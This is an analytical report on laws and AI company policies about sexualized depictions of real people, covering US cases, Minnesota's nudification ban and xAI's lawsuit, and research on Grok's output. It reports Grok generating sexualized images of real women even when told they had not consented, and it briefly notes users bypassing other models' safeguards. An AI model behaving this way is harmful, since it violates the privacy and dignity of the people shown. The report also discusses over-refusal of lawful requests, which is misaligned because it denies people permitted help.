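Congress did not define "public concern", but American courts have long used the phrase in free-speech cases. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court applied it to speech about political, social or other matters that concern the community, and to subjects of legitimate news interest. Sexual images don't qualify just because the person in them has a public role. In *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004), a police officer had sold sexual videos of himself in uniform, and the Court held that they were not a matter of public concern because the public learned nothing from them about how the police department worked.

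Authentic images of a politician sometimes qualify as a matter of public concern. Katie Hill, a former member of Congress, sued the Daily Mail under California law for publishing intimate photographs of her. In 2021 a judge dismissed her claim, partly because the photographs allegedly showed her with a campaign staffer and so bore on her fitness for office. But the newspaper could have reported the relationship without printing the pictures, which weakens this reasoning.

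The condition is harder to apply to forgeries. Suppose someone publishes a realistic fake of a senator having sex with a lobbyist. The publisher could argue that such an affair is a matter of public concern. If a court accepted that, the Act would offer the least protection against the most damaging political lies. A better reading is that the depicted scene is not a matter of public concern because it never happened. The forgery may well be newsworthy, but a newspaper can report on it without showing the sexual imagery.

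A new image can't inform voters about anything the senator did, so an AI model can give the public-concern condition very little weight when a user asks for one.

### Actors and adult performers

Suppose an actress appeared topless in one film. Posting a still from that scene is not an offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because it shows what she voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting. Does the same reasoning apply to a realistic fake of her topless at an awards ceremony?

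The more natural reading is that she, like the adult film performer discussed earlier, keeps her protection, because she never exposed the scene shown in the fake. The Act uses the same phrase for authentic images, which supports that reading. If earlier exposure of the body were enough, a woman who once sunbathed topless on a public beach would have no protection if a former partner leaked a topless picture taken in her bedroom.

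Performers have less protection when someone reposts their real work. If a woman sells a video to subscribers and one of them posts it publicly, the subscriber probably commits no offence under the Act, even though she never agreed to the posting, because she had already exposed its contents in a commercial setting. She may still be able to use the platform-removal process, which depends on consent and contains neither of the two conditions. The 2022 civil statute does not help her because it excludes commercial pornography unless someone produced it through force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion.

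English law deals with the problem more neatly by tying an exemption to a particular image. A person who shares an intimate image is exempt if the person shown had already agreed to that image being public, or if the sharer reasonably believed so. The exemption covers a still from a released film but not a new fake of the actor.

### Parody and privacy in the American courts

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far US legislators can restrict sexualized depictions of real people. Two lines of cases are relevant, one on parody and one on real intimate images.

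The leading parody case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had published a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom called it a parody. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact, but still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for such distress without proving a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court rejected outrageousness as a sufficient standard because it would let jurors punish speakers whose views or taste they disliked.

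The other line of cases is about privacy. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to get a sexual video of her, then sent it to dozens of people and posted it online. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing such images. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *People v. Austin*, the case of the woman who sent her relatives a neighbour's pictures, the Illinois Supreme Court applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the state's law protected privacy much as medical-records laws do, and that the pictures were a purely private matter.

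*Hustler* offers little protection for a convincing forged nude of a politician, because the image can make viewers believe something false. A photorealistic nude with a large "fake" label is a harder case. It makes no false claim, so *Hustler* may protect it if the person is a public figure. It also reveals no real body, so *Casillas* and *Austin*, which concerned real images, do not clearly apply. American legislators therefore take a greater constitutional risk if they follow the EU in banning realistic images that deceive nobody. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these laws, and it declined to hear Austin's appeal.

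### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In 2026, Minnesota's legislature instead passed HF 1606, a law that targets companies offering nudification tools. Three women testified in favour of the bill after the same man altered their pictures. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said that he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. The vote was 132 to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026).

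Minnesota's law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. It also bans advertising such services and lets the depicted person sue, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. The law does not penalize users.

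Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, an image is nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. Someone can be identifiable from personal information displayed with the image, so a name in a caption is enough. The intimate parts are the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, a list taken from the state's criminal code on sexual assault, and the law does not explicitly require them to be bare.

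This makes HF 1606 very broad. In *Judge*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who reads the law as forbidding Grok from turning a picture of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini, even at her own request. Masnick supports action against non-consensual nudification but complains that legislators ignored the features that had saved their earlier law in *Casillas*.

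| Feature | Minnesota's earlier law, upheld in *Casillas* | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares a private sexual image | The service that lets a user make a nudified image |
| Consent | No offence if the person agreed | Not mentioned |
| State of mind | Intentional sharing, by someone who knew or should have known that the person had not agreed | None required |
| Distribution | Required | Not required |
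| Exemptions | Several, including one for matters of public interest | Tools that require substantial human skill |

### The arguments on each side

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. It argues that the law is overbroad, which means that the law prohibits too much protected speech in relation to its legitimate uses. The company concedes that the state probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But it objects that HF 1606 punishes AI platforms for helping users to create lawful images, as MPR News (2026) reports. Its complaint includes satirical pictures of Donald Trump and Elon Musk in scant clothing. Another of its examples, according to Gizmodo, is an AI-generated image of the politicians J.D. Pritzker and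 Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

The US Justice Department has filed in support of xAI (The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*).

In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Ellison's main reply is that the law regulates a tool, not speech. On this view, a company that lets people undress others in photographs is no more a speaker than a company that sells lock picks to people who break into bookshops. However, the law applies only when a picture shows particular parts of the body, so a court has to consider the picture's content. A ban on cameras that could photograph those parts of the body would also regulate a tool, but few judges would think it had nothing to do with expression.

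The state also argues that xAI can't speak for users who want to make nudified images, because the company says it forbids them to do so. This is a fair point about nudes of people who haven't consented, but it is weaker for images of shirtless politicians, which xAI presumably wants its users to be able to make.

On consent, the state points out that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true of most such pictures, but a camera can't show a woman how she might look after breast reconstruction. The state could have made a stronger argument, that a consent exception would be easy to abuse because a service usually can't tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed. The EU's own ban does include a consent exception, though.

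The state says that the law "fully exempts" satire because parody is by definition something nobody could reasonably take as fact. *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes, gives this position some support. Christopher Kohls had made a video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris and labelled it "PARODY". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the Eighth Circuit agreed that he lacked standing to challenge the election law. According to the Southeastern Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, he could not sue because his videos were parodies.

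But the test in HF 1606 is whether viewers would believe that the intimate part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe that the event took place. Nobody would think that the two politicians really sumo wrestled, yet some viewers might well assume that the bodies were accurate. And if a parody label takes an image outside the law, as the state's reading implies, a service could label every nude it produced "parody" and claim the same exemption.

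The state has a stronger argument about proportions. Someone who challenges a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In its own complaint, xAI mentions more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026 and 50,000 suspended accounts, but it offers no comparable count of the lawful images that HF 1606 would block.

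Another dispute concerns fault. The law applies even if a company did not know about a nudified image and was not careless in allowing it, so a company with good safeguards could still owe $500,000 if a user got past them. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers would stop selling any books they had not inspected, including lawful ones. An AI provider facing the same risk would probably block every swimsuit edit. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. The English and EU supply laws avoid much of this problem by taking a company's precautions into account.

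### The rulings so far

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. A court deciding such a request considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest.

Judge Donovan Frank first refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban before it took effect on 1 August. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months to act after the governor signed the law (Frank's *Order* (2026)). On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm", and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s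 AI nudification ban* (2026)). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said the court would consider them fully later (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)).

Masnick thinks three months is a normal amount of time to prepare a constitutional challenge, especially to a law not yet in force. The Supreme Court has also said that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms is an irreparable injury. But the state cited a 2026 decision in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the lower court had presumed irreparable harm in a free-speech case, so Frank had some authority for requiring separate proof of that harm.

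xAI appealed on the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may think that xAI is likely to win, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order does not strike the law down. It may not stop victims from suing under the law either, because xAI's case is against the attorney general alone.

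The appeal was still to come on 4 November, when the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. No court has yet decided whether offering an image generator is speech, which level of scrutiny applies, or whether a law like this one needs a consent exception. The meaning of "intimate part" is also unsettled. The state has suggested that the federal courts refer that question to the Minnesota Supreme Court, which could save part of the law by reading the term to cover only bare skin.

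### Does fame imply consent?

A user who wants a sexual picture of a singer might argue that she chose a public life, profits from her looks and must expect such pictures. This argument is loosely related to a respectable legal idea. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court made it harder for public figures than for private people to win defamation cases, partly because public figures have usually accepted the risk of closer scrutiny and partly because they can reply in the media.

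Public figures accept scrutiny, but that does not mean they agree to be depicted sexually. A politician who runs for office invites criticism of her votes, her competence and perhaps her honesty, and a fake nude does not criticize any of these. She also cannot answer it effectively, because a public denial draws more people to the picture. The American, English and EU definitions of consent do not treat a public career as agreement.

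Many people also become famous without choosing to, such as crime victims and politicians' children. A rule that removed protection from famous people would expose them when strangers were most interested in them. It would also expose the people whom image models can depict most easily. A model trained on thousands of pictures of a film star may be able to depict her from her name alone. Most of those affected would be women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes.

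A more modest version of the argument is that someone who has already shown much of their body in public has less to lose. Minnesota's brief discusses a competitive swimmer who appears in public in a Speedo. The state says his dignity is affected differently from that of a fully dressed man whom software has put into one. That seems right, and it suggests that the swimmer's own choices matter more than his fame. He has chosen to be seen in a Speedo at the pool, so an edit that puts him in one on the medal podium is probably a minor wrong, if it is one at all. But he hasn't chosen to be seen naked, and his swimming career gives a model no evidence that he would agree to it.

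Fame affects how a model should handle requests that don't require a new sexual depiction. For example, the model can discuss an actress's nude scene in a film review or explain a politician's sex scandal, because both are already part of public life.

### Political satire and sexual realism

The First Amendment restricts governments, so an AI provider can lawfully refuse to make a picture that a state could not ban. But a provider that refused to make any unflattering picture of a politician would deprive people of a useful form of mockery. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Fortune that he was "almost positive" that courts would strike down Minnesota's election deepfake law, because the First Amendment has no exception for false political speech. Courts have been more willing to uphold laws on intimate images because those laws protect privacy rather than the accuracy of political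 debate.

The two interests conflict less often than xAI's examples suggest, since most satire doesn't depend on a realistic naked body. Suppose a user wants to mock a president's vanity by showing him as a bare-chested strongman. A model can reasonably make this as a cartoon or a photorealistic picture, because a man's bare chest is not usually sexual. If the user asks for a photorealistic picture of the same president having sex with a foreign leader, the model should refuse. It could instead offer a cartoon of the president as the other leader's lapdog, which makes the same political point without sexualizing either of them.

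Some satirists will object that the realism or the nudity is essential to their message. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a man could wear a jacket with an obscenity about the military draft, partly because banning particular words risks suppressing the ideas they express. The same reasoning could apply to images. In 2025 the television series *South Park* broadcast a deepfake of Donald Trump undressing in a desert. It was plainly political satire and probably too absurd to count as a digital forgery under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

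A model that refused to help make that sequence would block some lawful satire. The loss would be fairly small, because a television studio can produce the sequence in other ways and have its lawyers review it before broadcast. A model's output gets no such review, and anyone could call a realistic nude of a local councillor "satire".

A model has more latitude with text. A user might ask for a sketch about a senator who campaigns for family values while having an affair. The model can write it, ridicule the senator and refer to the affair throughout. If the user then asks for an explicit sex scene, the model can decline that part and still finish the sketch.

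## What AI companies' rules say and how their systems behave

AI companies publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a product, and some also publish documents describing how the model itself should respond. Nearly all the rules on minors are flat bans. For adults, companies differ over whether they base their rules on consent, sexual content or the use of a real person's likeness, and OpenAI uses different tests in different documents.

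### OpenAI's two tests for adults

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". This consent rule does not limit "content" to images, so a sexual story about a named colleague might count. Another clause forbids using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of the colleague would not breach that clause, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but it could still breach the first.

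Both clauses are unchanged from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), although the Grok controversy occurred between the two versions. OpenAI did expand the passage on minors to name sextortion and list "sexualizing children" as a separate prohibited use.

The Model Spec, which governs the model's own behaviour, mainly restricts content based on whether it is sexual. Under the wording in place in June 2026, quoted by الكرمي (2026), in *تشير الأبحاث إلى أن ChatGPT يمكن أن يتم برمجته لإنشاء صور جنسية*, the assistant should not produce erotica or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such material is appropriate. "Non-consensual" here describes the activity shown, so a picture of two real people having consensual sex doesn't depict non-consensual activity, even if neither of them agreed to the depiction.

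The two documents can therefore lead to different outcomes. A woman who asks for an erotic picture of herself as a present for her husband does not breach the usage policy's ban on non-consensual content, but under the Model Spec the model should normally refuse because the picture is erotica. A novelist's request for a sex scene between two living politicians might fit the Model Spec's artistic exception, in which case a refusal would have to be based on the consent rule.

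A third OpenAI document, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, went further than either. As of July 2025, it told users not to edit images of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Taken literally, this rules out cropping a friend out of a group photograph without their consent. The rule is hard to reconcile with the Guardian's test, in which ChatGPT removed a hijab, although the portraits in that test were AI-generated.

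In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have relaxed the company's rule on sexual content. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The mode would have allowed sexually explicit text for verified adults but kept the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video (Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*). Most of the image laws also treat text more leniently than pictures.

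Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the Grok controversy alarmed investors and that OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time. Errors in age prediction concern the age of readers, which is a separate issue from the consent of real people named in a story.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including people who reach Claude through another company's product. An early version banned pornographic content. The September 2025 version still barred erotic chats and depictions of sex acts, with no exception for real adults who consent to being depicted.

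Anthropic's rules matter mostly for text. In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude did not produce images or video and so could not make image-based CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Claude still couldn't edit images when the Guardian tested it in 2026.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, contains seven "hard constraints" that Claude must obey whatever anyone tells it. One is never to generate child sexual abuse material, according to besthub.dev's *Anthropic Releases New Claude Constitution*. No hard constraint deals with sexual depictions of adults. Whether Claude produces them depends on the usage policy and on its judgement of the likely harm, and the constitution treats the consent of the people who would be harmed as one consideration among several.

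The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, and separately banned sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification. Consent rarely changes what is allowed, because the second ban covers even a consensual nude made for a partner's pleasure. Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

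xAI's written rule for real people was the strictest of these. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and did not mention consent. That is close to a blanket rule, but a picture of a colleague in a bikini probably doesn't count as pornographic. In January 2026 xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones.

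Some of Meta's rules became public through a leak in August 2025, when Reuters published details of an internal document telling staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could produce. The chatbots were to refuse requests for nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. For a merely suggestive request, the document proposed deflecting with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The response depended on how sexual the picture would be, regardless of whether she had consented.

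The same document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The passages were about the user's age, but a child in a romantic roleplay is also one of the people depicted, so a ban limited to images would not have covered these conversations.

| Company and document | What the rule on adults turns on | Minors | Text |
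|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: usage policies, November 2026 | Consent | Absolute ban on sexualization | Covered |
| OpenAI: Model Spec, June 2026 | Sexual content, with exceptions for context | Absolute ban | Same rule as images |
| Anthropic: constitution, January 2026, and usage policy, September 2025 | Sexual content | Absolute ban | Covered; Claude's main output |
| Google: prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Consent and sexual content | Ban | Same rule as images |
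| xAI: acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Real likeness, if pornographic | Ban | Unclear for adults |
| Meta: internal standards, August 2025 | How sexual the depiction of a real person is | Romantic chat allowed until Meta removed the passages | More lenient than images |

These policies apply to services that the companies run themselves. Anyone who downloads a model can alter it, and much of the AI-generated sexual material online comes from downloaded models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a few of them, including the Wan 2 series, whose variants spread mainly through a small number of sites such as CivitAI.

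### The ban on sexualizing minors

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec put only one subject, sexual content involving minors, in its fully prohibited category (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). If a user pastes in an explicit story, ChatGPT may translate or summarise it if it is about adults, but not if it is about a child. The Spec allows non-graphic discussion of topics such as sex education and abuse, so a 15-year-old who needs help with a police statement should still get it.

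OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit sexualizing minors even in fiction. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) treats users' attempts to get the model to write stories or act out roleplays that sexualize minors as violations. Anthropic's policy forbids sexualizing minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Children's Safety Protections*. Both companies' rules therefore go well beyond the image statutes, which barely cover text.

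In the September 2025 post, OpenAI also says that it reports all uploads of CSAM and requests for it to NCMEC and immediately bans the account. On 16 November 2026 the company added a milder response. ChatGPT now warns users who seek material that sexualizes children, directs them to specialist support and suspends their accounts for 24 hours, and OpenAI permanently removes repeat offenders (Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026)). The warning may be meant for people whose prompts fall short of a clear request for CSAM. The approach is plausible because someone who is beginning to offend may respond to an offer of help, but it also restores the account the next day to a person who has shown a sexual interest in children.

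On the same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool that the company is sharing with selected partners. In early tests, it caught the same number of abusive images as the partners' existing methods while flagging 48% fewer images overall, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. Fewer false flags matter to the people who review the images and to parents whose bath-time photographs might otherwise be sent for review.

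Models' refusals of requests about minors are harder to measure than their refusals of requests about adults. OpenAI points out that US law prohibits testing a model by trying to produce CSAM, even simulated CSAM. Independent researchers face the same restriction, so most published tests use requests about adults.

### Registering consent

The best-developed attempt to record consent was in Sora, OpenAI's video app. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a feature called "characters", originally "cameos". Users made a short recording of their face and voice, which the app used to verify their identity and reproduce their likeness. They chose who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video containing it, including other people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who had not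 registered.

Users could also upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI placed stricter limits on videos made from these photographs than on videos made with characters, and even stricter limits on images of children and young-looking people.

Sora blocked sexual material regardless of who had registered, by checking prompts, frames and audio transcripts. A woman could authorise her boyfriend to show her surfing but not undressed. OpenAI evidently trusted the register to prevent embarrassment and impersonation and to protect ordinary privacy, where a mistake does less damage than in sexual videos.

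Such a register probably would not satisfy the EU's definition of consent by itself if a provider used it for intimate images. Revocation and identity checks would help, but the EU wording requires consent "for that generation or manipulation", and a character's owner gave permission to a person, not for a particular video. Sora showed owners the drafts only after they had been generated. A provider would probably need the owner to approve each video, or at least a clear description of it, before anyone generates it.

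OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, leaving little evidence on how well registration worked. The company has not published figures on how often people registered someone else's likeness or attested falsely.

Other schemes leave it to the people depicted to opt out. In 2025 OpenAI offered public figures a form to ask that its image generator not depict them. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Lawfare that CivitAI had also claimed people could ask it to prevent models of themselves. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires affirmative consent, which a person does not give by failing to opt out, and private individuals are the least likely to know that they can opt out.

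Companies have generally built more tools to enforce the age rule than the consent rule. A picture contains some evidence of a person's age but usually doesn't show whether they gave permission. In a letter about the first version of Sora, which Senator Jeanne Shaheen published, OpenAI said it had built a classifier to predict whether an image or its caption involved someone under 18. To stop people using a likeness without permission, the company said it relied on monitoring and on enforcing its policy.

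### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok had produced sexualized images of real people before its best-known failure. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that the "spicy" setting of its video generator undressed Taylor Swift, though the reporter hadn't asked for this. In December xAI let Grok edit images on X. Users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results in public.

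*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how making sexualized images with Grok on X differed from earlier abuse. Someone who wanted a synthetic nude of a classmate used to need a tool, a photograph of her, a private place to generate the image and somewhere to post it. On X, the photograph was often already there, and a single reply was enough to generate and post the image. The woman might see the result immediately, underneath her own post.

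The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in that period, used an AI tool to help classify the sample, and scaled up the result. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to sexualize children.

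A sample of 20,000 is large enough that chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million sexualized images. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The definition of a sexualized image matters more than sampling error. The Center counted realistic images of people in underwear or swimwear and did not examine the prompts, so its total can include invented people and adults who asked for pictures of themselves. The total is good evidence that Grok was producing sexualized images on an enormous scale, but it doesn't show how many were non-consensual.

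X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Lefkowitz argued in an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues that this made money from the feature without dealing with the risk. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures also applied to paying users and made no exception for people who consented.

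Reuters tested the new restrictions in the second half of January. Its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. The difficulty of verifying consent can't explain Grok's failures, because it complied even when users said there was no consent.

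### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology provide the most detailed evidence of what Grok did after the restrictions. X declined their request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations. Of these, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of those.

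The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight AI model, to classify each conversation by whether the user had asked for a non-consensual intimate image and whether Grok had supplied one. The model classified 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all conversations examined. The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to see the material.

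The researchers couldn't ask the people depicted whether they had consented, so they looked at how users described them. In 1,469 conversations the user wrote about someone else, and in 57 the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving out those 57 gives the study's lower figure of 2.94%. Some users who wrote about someone else may have had permission, and some who claimed to be the person in the picture may have been lying. The next section discusses how a model should treat that claim.

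The 3% is a share of the images Grok made, not of the requests it received. The study excluded conversations in which Grok produced no image, so it can't show how often Grok refused. It also can't show whether the January restrictions helped. The Center found that about 65% of images were sexualized, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the problem had nearly disappeared, because the Center counted any realistic sexualized image, while the Delft team counted only images of real people that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualize. The researchers say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

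The true number may also be somewhat higher than 1,526. To check Qwen3.5, three researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. It missed fewer than 2% of the true cases in that sample, which suggests one miss among the 100 conversations it had not flagged. But there were more than 47,000 unflagged conversations in total, and if it missed 1% of them, that would add about 470 cases. One miss is too few to support a precise correction, but the low error rate in the sample does not show that the undercount is small.

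The edits were often gradual. Three-quarters of the conversations involved at least two of the types below.

| Type of edit requested | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| Sexualized outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| Swapping in a specific costume | 28.4% |
| Adding effects, props or other people | 25.5% |
| Changing the pose or angle | 20.2% |
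| Changing the material or its transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarging parts of the body | 10.3% |
| Altering the structure of a garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Changing facial features | 5.1% |

Swimwear, the clothing most associated with the January controversy, is near the bottom of the list. X's restrictions may have worked better on those requests than on others, but without earlier data this is a guess. Many of the resulting pictures would not show an intimate part as the TAKE IT DOWN Act defines it, and a filter that checks only for nudity would let them through. Fontana and colleagues recommend judging the whole conversation, including the original photograph and earlier edits, before Grok posts anything.

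Most conversations (85.9%) targeted one person, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25.1%, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7% and politicians 5.3%. Musk was among the people named most often.

The 22.7% figure for private individuals needs a wide margin of error because Qwen3.5, which assigned the roles, agreed with the human reviewers only 52% of the time. The researchers call the figure conservative because some people in other categories may be private individuals. But it is conservative only if more private people were put in other categories than public people were put in this one, which the study does not establish. It is still safe to conclude that not all the targets were famous.

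A small number of users produced many of the confirmed cases. The cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the data who had Grok make an image. Of these, 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. Suspending those nine early would have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, if they hadn't opened new accounts. Only a better refusal rule would have stopped the 669 users who produced only one case each.

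### When models depart from the rules

Grok has the worst documented record, but other systems have also produced images that their makers' rules prohibit. In August 2025 Reuters found that chatbots imitating female celebrities on Meta's platforms had produced realistic pictures of them in lingerie. Meta said that its policies prohibited such pictures and that it had failed to enforce them. OpenAI and Google have publicly committed to preventing non-consensual intimate imagery, but researchers have shown that users can bypass their safeguards, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) and The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026).

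A written rule is a target for training, and a model may not meet it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to cover unusual situations. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own published statements about how their models should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It covered behaviour in general, so it doesn't show how often models break their developers' rules on sexualized depictions. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume that products follow the policies compared above.

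### Evidence of over-refusal

A model can also refuse too much, but evidence about this is limited. General tests such as XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measure whether a chatbot refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They don't measure how often a model refuses an adult who wants a picture of themselves or a nurse who needs an anatomical drawing. Users complain about such refusals online, but people who got what they wanted rarely post about it, so the complaints don't show how common the refusals are.

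The Delft figures offer an indirect estimate. Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations, and the reviewer rejected 1,117 of them (42%) as outside the study's definition. If X had used that model as an automatic filter, it would have blocked the images in those conversations too. Most users would not have noticed, because the 1,117 were about 2.3% of all the other image conversations. Some of the rejected cases were probably borderline rather than clear mistakes, since the human annotators who labelled the test sample sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

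Mistakes of this kind may affect women more than men. In 2023 the Guardian ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's classifier rated a photograph demonstrating a breast examination as sexually explicit with 82% confidence. If an image service relies on similar classifiers, it will wrongly refuse women who ask for ordinary or medical pictures of themselves more often than it wrongly refuses men.

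Company rules require many of the refusals that frustrate consenting adults. ChatGPT is following the Model Spec, for example, when it declines a woman's request for an erotic picture of herself. A study that measured refusals against company policy would record no error, but one that used English law would record the refusal of a lawful request.

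## What a model can know when it decides

Each refusal rule depends on a fact about the person depicted, and a model usually has to infer that fact from a few typed words or a photograph.

| Rule | Fact to establish | Usual evidence | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Whether the person agreed to this depiction | What the user types | Nearly every request |
| Age | Whether the person is, or looks, under 18 | Face, body, setting, any stated age | People who look between about 15 and 27 |
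| Blanket | Whether the person is real and identifiable | An uploaded photograph or a name | Ordinary names, chance likenesses |

### How sure a model needs to be about consent

Let p be the probability that the depicted person agreed, B the benefit of complying with a request if they did, and L the harm of complying if they did not. Complying has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × L, while refusing has neither. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if p > L/(B + L).

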